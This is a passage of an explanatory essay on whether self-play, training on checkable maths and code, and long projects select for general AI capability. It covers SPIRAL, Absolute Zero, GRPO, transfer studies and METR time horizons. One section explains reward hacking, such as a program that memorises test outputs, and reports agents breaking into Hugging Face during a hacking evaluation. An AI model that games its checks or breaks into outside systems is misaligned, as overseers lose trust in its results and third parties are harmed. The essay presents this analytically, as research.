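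In these simulations, the learner only had to pick its next strategy from the sample, whereas in real training it has to discover one. Cycles may also occur at the highest skill levels, since the one described earlier, among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs, includes a superhuman player.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, don't always shrink as play improves. Czarnecki and colleagues found that they widened in Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide their soldiers between several battlefields. Balduzzi and colleagues got much better results in this game than with ordinary self-play by training a population whose members concentrated on the opponents they could already beat. A very cyclic game may have no best player, so competition in it can favour a collection of specialists over one general system.

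### Language models that play games

The hide-and-seek agents started with random networks, but researchers have since tried competition on language models, which have already learned a great deal from text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, which uses three cards. The same model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move, and is rewarded only for the final result.

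They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although it had not trained on any such questions. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7.

Training against an opponent that was also learning seems to have mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained the model against a fixed opponent, one of Google's Gemini models, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it gained less on the benchmarks than it did from self-play. In self-play, it won about half its games throughout training, because its opponents were recent versions of itself that improved at nearly the same rate.

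A model can also set problems for itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write short programming problems and to solve them. In some problems, the model is given a program and its input and must work out the output. In others, it must find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the programs to check the answers.

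The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The reward for setting a problem is 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is zero if the solver always fails. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the reward for setting the problem is 7/8. With four successes it is 1/2, and with none or eight it is zero. The model therefore earns the most for setting problems that it can only just solve.

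The next table gives average scores before and after training. The two papers used different benchmarks, so gains can be compared only within each paper.

| Training | Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| SPIRAL | Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| SPIRAL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
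| SPIRAL | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

### How much came from the earlier training

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The 14-billion-weight Qwen coder started level with the 7-billion one and gained more, while the Llama models gained little from either method. SPIRAL also did little for the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning. If the contests themselves were the source of the new ability, we would expect different models to gain more similar amounts.

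The games are also too simple to have taught much mathematics. Training on three-card poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games did. The model probably already had the necessary knowledge from text, and the game gave it practice using that knowledge. Liu and colleagues had another language model search the written records for particular habits of reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values, which poker rewards directly, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

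*Absolute Zero* takes its name from the last stage of training, in which a model learns from problems it sets itself, with none written by people. The method starts from a pretrained model because a network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would get no useful signal. How the method compared with other training also depended on the starting model. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an average of about 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 from Alibaba's own further training of that model. Starting from the coding version, it reached 50.4, 1.8 points above the best model of that size that Zhao and colleagues compared it with, even though that model had trained on problems collected by people.

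In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make it easier to separate the contributions of imitation and self-play. They had a language model write 26 new games, and a second model from a different family program each game independently from its description. They rejected any game whose two versions ever gave different results. Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model playing against itself at these games and the three from SPIRAL, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Its own self-play then raised the average to 64.9.

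Imitating a stronger model produced 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and competition between learners at the end added the other 2.4. Most of the gain from imitation did not depend on the new games, since imitating the same teacher on the three original games gave a score of 60.6, and imitating it on reasoning problems that were not games gave 60.8.

Other work from 2026 also finds that training on games can improve performance on other tasks under some conditions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model on alternative moves ranked by a search program in various games. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its score on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 39.9%, although about a quarter of its moves in the positions tested were still illegal. The amount of transfer depended on the model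 family and the reasoning settings.

*Stratagem* (2026) objects that a game's result doesn't show whether a player used reasoning that would help elsewhere or tricks that work only in that game. Ngo (2020) made much the same objection to scores in general. *Stratagem* proposes an extra reward for abstract reasoning, but this brings back the problem of the judge, because something other than the game then has to decide which reasoning deserves the reward.

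Text training and competition may still work together. Czarnecki and colleagues note that a learner with some initial skill, for example from imitating people, starts higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to get through. Text could supply that skill, and competition could then reward play that no human has written down.

### Fixed games and open worlds

In the chess rating formula, a ten-point lead gives a player the same expected score whether both players are grandmasters or beginners. At any level, a player with an equal opponent expects to win only half the available points and can gain more by improving, whereas a system that is almost perfect at a fixed examination has almost nothing left to gain. This is the best reason to think that competition could keep selecting for ability at every level.

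Competition against other learners stops selecting for greater ability once both players are perfect, as soon happens in noughts and crosses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies in their version of hide-and-seek are "inherently bounded" and probably don't go beyond the six stages they saw.

Setting problems avoids this limit, since there is no longest or hardest program. But *Absolute Zero* gives the same reward whether a problem is hard because it needs a new idea or a long, tedious calculation. The problems could keep getting harder without requiring more intelligence, as addition problems do when the numbers get longer.

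In an open world, competitors can change what they compete over. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is how life solved the "problem problem", the need for a steady supply of new challenges. Early photosynthesising organisms, for instance, added oxygen to the air, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it. Human societies likewise keep changing the rules that their members have to adapt to. Baker and colleagues hoped that competition in open-ended physical worlds could eventually teach agents an unlimited number of skills that matter to people.

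Legg's theorem about prediction gives this idea some support. For any predictor, a slightly more complex program can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Competition rewards a rival for becoming that program and then rewards the predictor for becoming more complex, so this escalation need not end.

However, a simple strategy may be enough to counter an intelligent opponent. If one player wins by guessing whether the other will show heads or tails, the second player can toss a coin, and then no predictor, however intelligent, can do better than chance. The hiders' final strategy was similar, since they locked up everything that a clever seeker might have used. Competitors can also win through speed, armour or numbers, in which case the contest selects for those instead of intelligence.

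Leibo and colleagues themselves doubt that autocurricula alone provide enough variety. They note that the mechanism should apply to other animals as much as to humans, and suggest that long cultural memory kept humans from cycling through the same strategies.

The experiments so far give little direct evidence of open-ended growth. Riding on boxes shows that a physical world can contain more strategies than its designers expected, but it led to only one more countermeasure. The work on language models suggests that the variety of contests matters even when the opponents learn. Li and colleagues found that transfer grew with the number of game families, and they describe the supply of games as a bottleneck, which is an instance of the problem problem. Their system uses a language model to write the games, but every game fits one of three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden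 cards, or negotiating over resources.

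## Mathematics, programming and other checkable problems

Computers can check answers to far more problems than people have turned into games. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run software on test inputs, or check every step of a formal proof. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. For example, it can multiply two primes to check that they produce a given number, even if it can't find the primes itself. The checker's problem-solving ability therefore doesn't limit how capable the trained model can become, and developers now put a large part of their training effort into checkable problems.

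Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for this change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver worked on AlphaZero, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably won't lead to superhuman intelligence in many important subjects. The best human data is running out, and it doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Training on human approval also limits what a system can learn, as in the example of the amateur who marks chess moves.

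Silver and Sutton prefer systems that act and learn from measured results, which they call grounded rewards. For instance, a system that designs materials could earn its reward from each material's measured strength. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

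They expect the same approach to work for health, education and science. But a fitness plan takes months to show results, while a program can mark an answer in mathematics almost instantly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives further reasons to use a program as the marker. It costs almost nothing, always gives the same answer the same score, and lets developers work out what they are rewarding. The guide acknowledges that a program mostly can't mark open-ended helpfulness, and advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can. Systems trained this way may therefore get the most practice at the tasks that are easiest to mark.

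### How a model learns from marked answers

Training usually starts with a model that has already learned from text. The model makes several separate attempts at a problem, and the marker gives each a reward, r, of 1 or 0. A widely used method called GRPO then gives each attempt a weight:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the average reward for the group of attempts, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how much they vary. Gradient descent makes the tokens in attempts with a positive weight more likely and those in attempts with a negative weight less likely.

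Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, including those in false starts before the right answer. Over many problems, though, habits that tend to lead to right answers are reinforced more than those that don't.

If the eight attempts are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The next table shows how often a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts.

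| Model's success rate on the problem | Groups of eight that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would need about 1,250 groups of eight attempts to get one useful group. Twenty-digit addition with all-or-nothing marks has the same reachability problem.

One remedy is to give partial credit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a model on programming tasks with detailed lists of requirements. An attempt that passed three of twelve checks on the requested changes earned 0.25, so the model could learn even from a group in which every attempt fell short. An attempt earned nothing if it failed a test of something that had worked before.

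A model can also learn to solve hard problems by becoming more reliable at easy ones. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If practice on single steps raises their success rate to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The share of groups of eight attempts that give a signal then rises from about 2% to 77%.

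Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, including one based on a Rubik's cube. They trained language models only on single operations, then gave them new problems with two to five operations. A model's success rate on whole problems correlated strongly (0.69 to 0.96) with the product of its success rates on the separate steps. Training also made some problems solvable that the original models had almost never solved. However, some skills got worse as training raised the average reward.

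### New abilities or better use of old ones?

These experiments raise the question of whether the training creates abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to answer it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after training. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

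The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The original models could therefore already solve these problems before the training, though only rarely.

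For example, suppose the original model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the original model averages 10.5% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so it averages 96%. The trained model averages 50%, because training removed its rare successes on the second problem even as it made the model more reliable on the first.

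Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, which suggests that guessing explains little of the result on that set.

With an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution. An ability that appears once in 100 attempts is usable in practice, but one that appears once in 10³⁰ is not. Between these extremes, whether we call an ability "new" depends on how many attempts we allow. A model that goes from succeeding once in 100,000 attempts to nine times in ten has improved in an important way, even if no single step in its reasoning is new.

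The effect also varies with the task and the model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two models on 92,000 checkable problems from six domains. On a mathematics competition, the smaller original model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the larger original model never did. On a kind of logic puzzle that probably appears less often in text, both trained models solved problems that the original models did not. Sampling words more randomly from the trained models also improved their results with many attempts, so part of the loss that Yue and colleagues saw may be a loss of variety rather than ability.

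*ProRL* (2025), from a team at Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. According to Cheng and colleagues, it found that much longer training can produce strategies that the original model does not find even with many attempts, especially on tasks where it was weak. This fits the five-step example, because each gain in reliability makes harder problems available for the next stage.

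Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to help models with problems they could barely solve or could not solve at all. They identified these by giving a model 256 attempts at each problem. The teacher then supplied worked solutions for about twenty of them, and the model trained on these solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points.

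A few good examples can apparently bring many problems within reach. But a system better than every available teacher would have to find its own solutions by trial and error. For superintelligence, the important question is whether solving problems at one level keeps making the next level reachable. The experiments with single steps and longer training suggest that it can for some distance, but none of them shows how far.

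What a model learned before reinforcement learning still matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers controlled all the training data. Models could apply their reasoning in rare contexts only if their first stage of training had included at least a little material about them. With the same amount of computation, models that had an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning scored 10.8% higher on hard, unfamiliar tasks than models that went straight to reinforcement learning.

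### Does mathematics help with anything else?

A system could become superhuman at mathematics and remain a specialist, so whether mathematics selects for general intelligence depends on whether gains in it transfer to other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not transferred. Training method seemed to explain the difference between models whose gains transferred and those whose gains did not better than model size or design did.

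To check this, they trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate a larger model's written solutions. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for right answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
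| Other reasoning, such as programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both versions improved at mathematics, but imitation damaged the abilities least related to mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so". It probably changes the model less because it strengthens some of the model's own answers, whereas imitation trains the model to copy answers from another source.

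The size of the gains should be treated with some caution. On a test of planning, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training only on mathematics, but the starting score may have been so low partly because the original model could not present an answer properly.

To test for transfer between their six domains, Cheng and colleagues trained models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other domains. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly after training on the same kind of problem. The researchers suspect that the original models had been trained on far more mathematics, programming and science, so practice in any kind of reasoning helped them use that knowledge. Practice in other domains also helped less on harder tests than on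 easy ones.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The domains did not seem to compete much for capacity, which is encouraging for broad training. Concentrating on harder problems was riskier. With the easier mathematics problems removed, the score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

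*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy on new problems instead of reporting only test scores. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every other domain, by up to 25.9 points. But mathematics was the hardest subject to improve by training on something else, and training on database queries lowered its minimum by 4 points. Cheng and colleagues had found mathematics easy to improve by training on other subjects. The results may differ because the studies used different models, problems or measures, so neither pattern is a safe general rule.

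Mathematics may not be special as a training task, and training may not even need a program to mark the answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues trained versions of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. One version solved mathematics problems, and a program marked its answers. Another answered ordinary requests and was scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

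| Training | Mathematics exercises | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, marked by a program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on ordinary requests improved scores on the mathematics exercises and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. The original model had rarely lost marks for presentation, so most of the gain on the exercises came from fewer errors in reasoning. This amount of training probably teaches the model little mathematics, and seems mostly to make it reason more carefully with what it already knows. Correct marking helped most on the competition problems, where a plausible answer is least likely to be right.

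Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Training on mathematics improved conversation a lot, but much less than training with the reward model did. A comparison model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did no better at conversation. Checkable problems therefore seem to leave part of general ability unrewarded, at least at this scale. However, another language model judged the conversation tests, and it may have favored some of the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

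Larger models can gain a different kind of skill. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies training data, trained a model with a trillion weights on 1,700 programming tasks. Its score rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one, which tests adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On another, which tests building whole systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, it completed five of the 20 tasks, up from one.

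The original model's failures on the first of these benchmarks were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the target tests. Mehta and colleagues think the model learned to follow a task through by reading every requirement, testing its own work and not breaking what already worked. These habits could help in many kinds of work. But all six benchmarks involved computer tasks, Surge AI has an interest in showing that its data is valuable, and the result comes from a single training run.

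Training on code can also help before reinforcement learning begins. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared models trained on text alone with models trained on text and code. Including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%. Code contains long chains of steps that each depend exactly on earlier ones, so learning to predict it may train models to keep track of many things at once.

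### One number for many abilities

Transfer experiments test whether changing one kind of training affects performance on other tasks. Researchers can also study generality by comparing many models on many tests. Models that do well at mathematics usually also do well at programming and science. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a common factor, a single number for each model that predicts its scores on all the tests.

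The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index. Its basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. With a = 1, a model of ability 2 should score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4. A model of ability 3 should score 95%, 73% and 27%. This lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests.

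If the formula fits well, abilities tend to rise together, but this doesn't show that they have one cause. Countries that win many medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics, mainly because they are large and rich. Similarly, a newer language model usually has more weights, is trained on more text and gets more practice in every subject its developers care about. The factor also covers only abilities that benchmarks measure, and these are disproportionately checkable.

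Cheng and colleagues report results for two models trained from the same 32-billion-weight model. The one trained on mathematics scored 47.5% on a mathematics competition and 0.5% on logic puzzles, while the one trained on all six domains scored 34.9% and 45.2%. A difference in a single ability can't explain why the first model did better on one test and far worse on the other. A high common factor is therefore compatible with large gaps in performance, and training aimed at particular benchmarks can open or close them.

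### From AlphaProof to general models

General systems never caught up with specialists in chess, but mathematics has gone differently so far. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days.

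A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a general language model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

General models then moved on to much harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems with checkable answers, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level. When Epoch AI introduced this tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra later solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, so the tier can no longer be used to compare better systems.

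On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians need to check these before anyone counts them as discoveries. Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript.

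The success of general models suggests that broad knowledge is much more useful in mathematics than in chess. A proof may need an idea from a distant field, and the literature explains such ideas in ordinary language. But comparing these models with AlphaProof gives only a rough measure of the incentive for generality, because they probably had far more computation and data. Nobody has shown how well a specialist prover would do with the same resources.

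The two approaches can also work together. A general model can generate ideas in ordinary language while Lean checks the details, so the final mark doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the argument.

### The supply of hard theorems never runs out

Mathematics as a whole may have no ceiling, although any fixed set of problems does. If a program could calculate a maximum length for the shortest proof of any theorem n symbols long, it could also find out whether any statement has a proof by checking every string of symbols up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can find this out for every statement, so no program can calculate such a limit. For example, some theorems n symbols long have no proof of 10ⁿ symbols or fewer.

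There is therefore no limit to how hard theorems can be to prove. But unlimited difficulty does not by itself select for intelligence, just as it doesn't when the task is adding ever longer numbers. Given enough time, a simple program can find a proof of any theorem by listing all strings of symbols in order of length and checking whether each one is a proof of it.

Time limits change this. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so nobody could find even a fairly short proof by trying them all. A system that must answer within a day needs to know which approaches are promising. Theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to write down give no system an advantage, so the useful problems have proofs that are short enough to check but hard to find.

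One fixed method might solve even these problems. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. He saw that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. His question is closely related to P versus NP, the unsolved problem of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no. If they are wrong, and the fast method is practical, proving theorems might need only one clever program instead of ever greater intelligence.

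If they are right, proving hard theorems could keep rewarding better ideas, but those ideas might all be mathematical. A superhuman prover might be unable to solve problems about people, machines or diseases, just as AlphaZero can't do anything outside its games. Training is more likely to produce general intelligence if the problems come from many fields and the system has to turn a description of some part of the world into mathematics before solving each one. The theorem about proof lengths doesn't guarantee that variety, so a developer would have to build it into the training.

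Someone also has to choose which theorems to prove. Nearly all true statements are dull, such as a statement of what two enormous numbers add up to. A deep theorem and a dull one score the same on a proof checker, and the reward for setting problems in *Absolute Zero* has a similar weakness. Rewarding proofs does encourage some depth indirectly, because a concept that shortens many later proofs helps a system earn more rewards. Mathematicians may judge which questions matter partly by which ideas will be useful in this way, but their judgement also reflects what people want to understand, which no proof checker measures.

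### When passing the check isn't solving the problem

So far we have assumed that the marker is right. A proof checker nearly always is, but software tests often aren't. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the marker tries it on five lists. A program that just stores the five sorted lists gets full marks, though it can't sort any others. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward, so it makes the model more likely to write programs like this one.

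The danger grows as the problems get harder. Suppose a model tricks the marker in 1% of its attempts, however hard the problem is. If it honestly solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are tricks. If it honestly solves a hard problem only once in 10,000 attempts, about 99% of the rewarded attempts are tricks. Training a model beyond its present ability uses problems that it rarely solves, so the model can learn mostly tricks even if the marker is rarely fooled.

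Developers have several defences against tests that can be gamed and answer keys that are wrong. Mehta and colleagues hid the tests of the requested changes from the model, so that it couldn't write a program to fit them. Cheng and colleagues tried to remove problems with wrong answer keys by discarding any that a strong model never solved in 16 attempts. They also discarded any that a weak model solved more often than the strong one, since the weak model might have memorised a published mistake. But discarding the problems that a strong model never solves may also remove those that a better model should learn to solve next.

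*What Broke & Why* points out that models can exploit a learned reward model more easily than a fixed program, because the reward model only approximates what people want. This makes it harder to extend the training to work that a program can't check. Yin and colleagues' conversation scores with a reward model are useful evidence about a short training run, but much longer training might start to favour answers that score highly without being what people want.

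Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this problem is general. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. They point out that developers can't express exactly what they want as a score, and that training on a finite set of examples adds further errors, so the resulting system differs from the one they intended. A higher score usually still means a better result under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the score can rise without the result improving, or even as it gets worse. Nobody can calculate beforehand where this will start. They conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose systems.

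Their argument shows that the danger is real but probably treats different scores too much alike. In Lean, the only way to get a false theorem accepted is to find a fault in the checker or its assumptions, so the score may stay accurate under much stronger optimisation. Work that fails at the task can far more easily pass a marker that runs a few tests, or a person who glances at a report. Uncertainty about when a score becomes inaccurate is a good reason to watch for failure, but it isn't evidence that every score becomes inaccurate at a level of optimisation that developers will reach.

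A flawed marker can also keep selecting for general ability. A system can exploit a sorting test just by storing five lists, but exploiting a marker that runs on a real computer network may require it to understand software, security and the habits of the people who built the evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's marker worked.

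## Long projects in the real world, including AI research

Most problems that a program can grade take a person minutes or hours, but developing a drug, running a company or training a new AI model takes months or years. Long projects are promising tasks for producing general intelligence because they bring unforeseen problems. Someone who builds a hospital booking system may have to repair a server, read a privacy law and persuade doctors to change a form, and could not have predicted all of this at the start.

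Suppose a narrow system has a large set of tricks, and each hour of work has a 1% chance of raising a problem that none of them solves. The system would finish 99% of one-hour tasks and 67% of 40-hour ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, counts a work month as 167 hours and a work year as 2,000, so the system would finish 19% of month-long projects and practically no year-long ones. A system that could work out unfamiliar problems would outscore it by up to one percentage point on the one-hour tasks and up to 81 points on the month-long projects. Richens and colleagues proved that longer goals also require a more accurate world model.

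Long projects do not necessarily select for general intelligence, because people can cut long work into short, routine pieces. A factory makes a car in thousands of steps, and most of the steps take a worker no more than a day each to learn. METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

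The factory works because engineers designed the process in advance, and they step in when something unexpected happens. Dividing up the work is often the hardest part of a project, and if people do it, the system that carries out the pieces can be narrow. Long projects select for generality only if later steps depend on earlier results in ways nobody could plan for, and the system itself has to respond.

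### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, the best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may work much faster.

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model about six times on every task, and fits a curve of the form

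log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is four hours, the model completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is only 48 minutes.

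The table gives some of the values METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its task set. METR later corrected a mistake in its method that affected these values.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
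| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The best models also failed few of the tasks. If a model completes 60% of even the longest tasks, its success curve falls to 50% beyond the range of the data, so the estimated horizon depends on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

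In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a work week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, horizons would reach a work month in a little over seven months and a work year in about 20 months.

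However, increasing the time horizon by the same multiple may not always be an equal gain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

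### Does a longer horizon mean a more general system?

A model could handle longer tasks because it copes with more kinds of problem, or only because it makes fewer careless mistakes. Toby Ord (2025) asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* whether success rates fall with task length the way radioactive material decays over time. If an agent has a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour, it completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in 1,000 ten-hour tasks. Cutting the chance of failure to 6.7% an hour would let it complete about half of all ten-hour tasks without giving it any new ability.

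METR's results suggest that careless mistakes are not the whole explanation. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded in all six attempts on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six on only about 2% of the tasks. GPT-5 evidently could do some kinds of task and not others, so part of the growth in horizons probably reflects a wider range of abilities.

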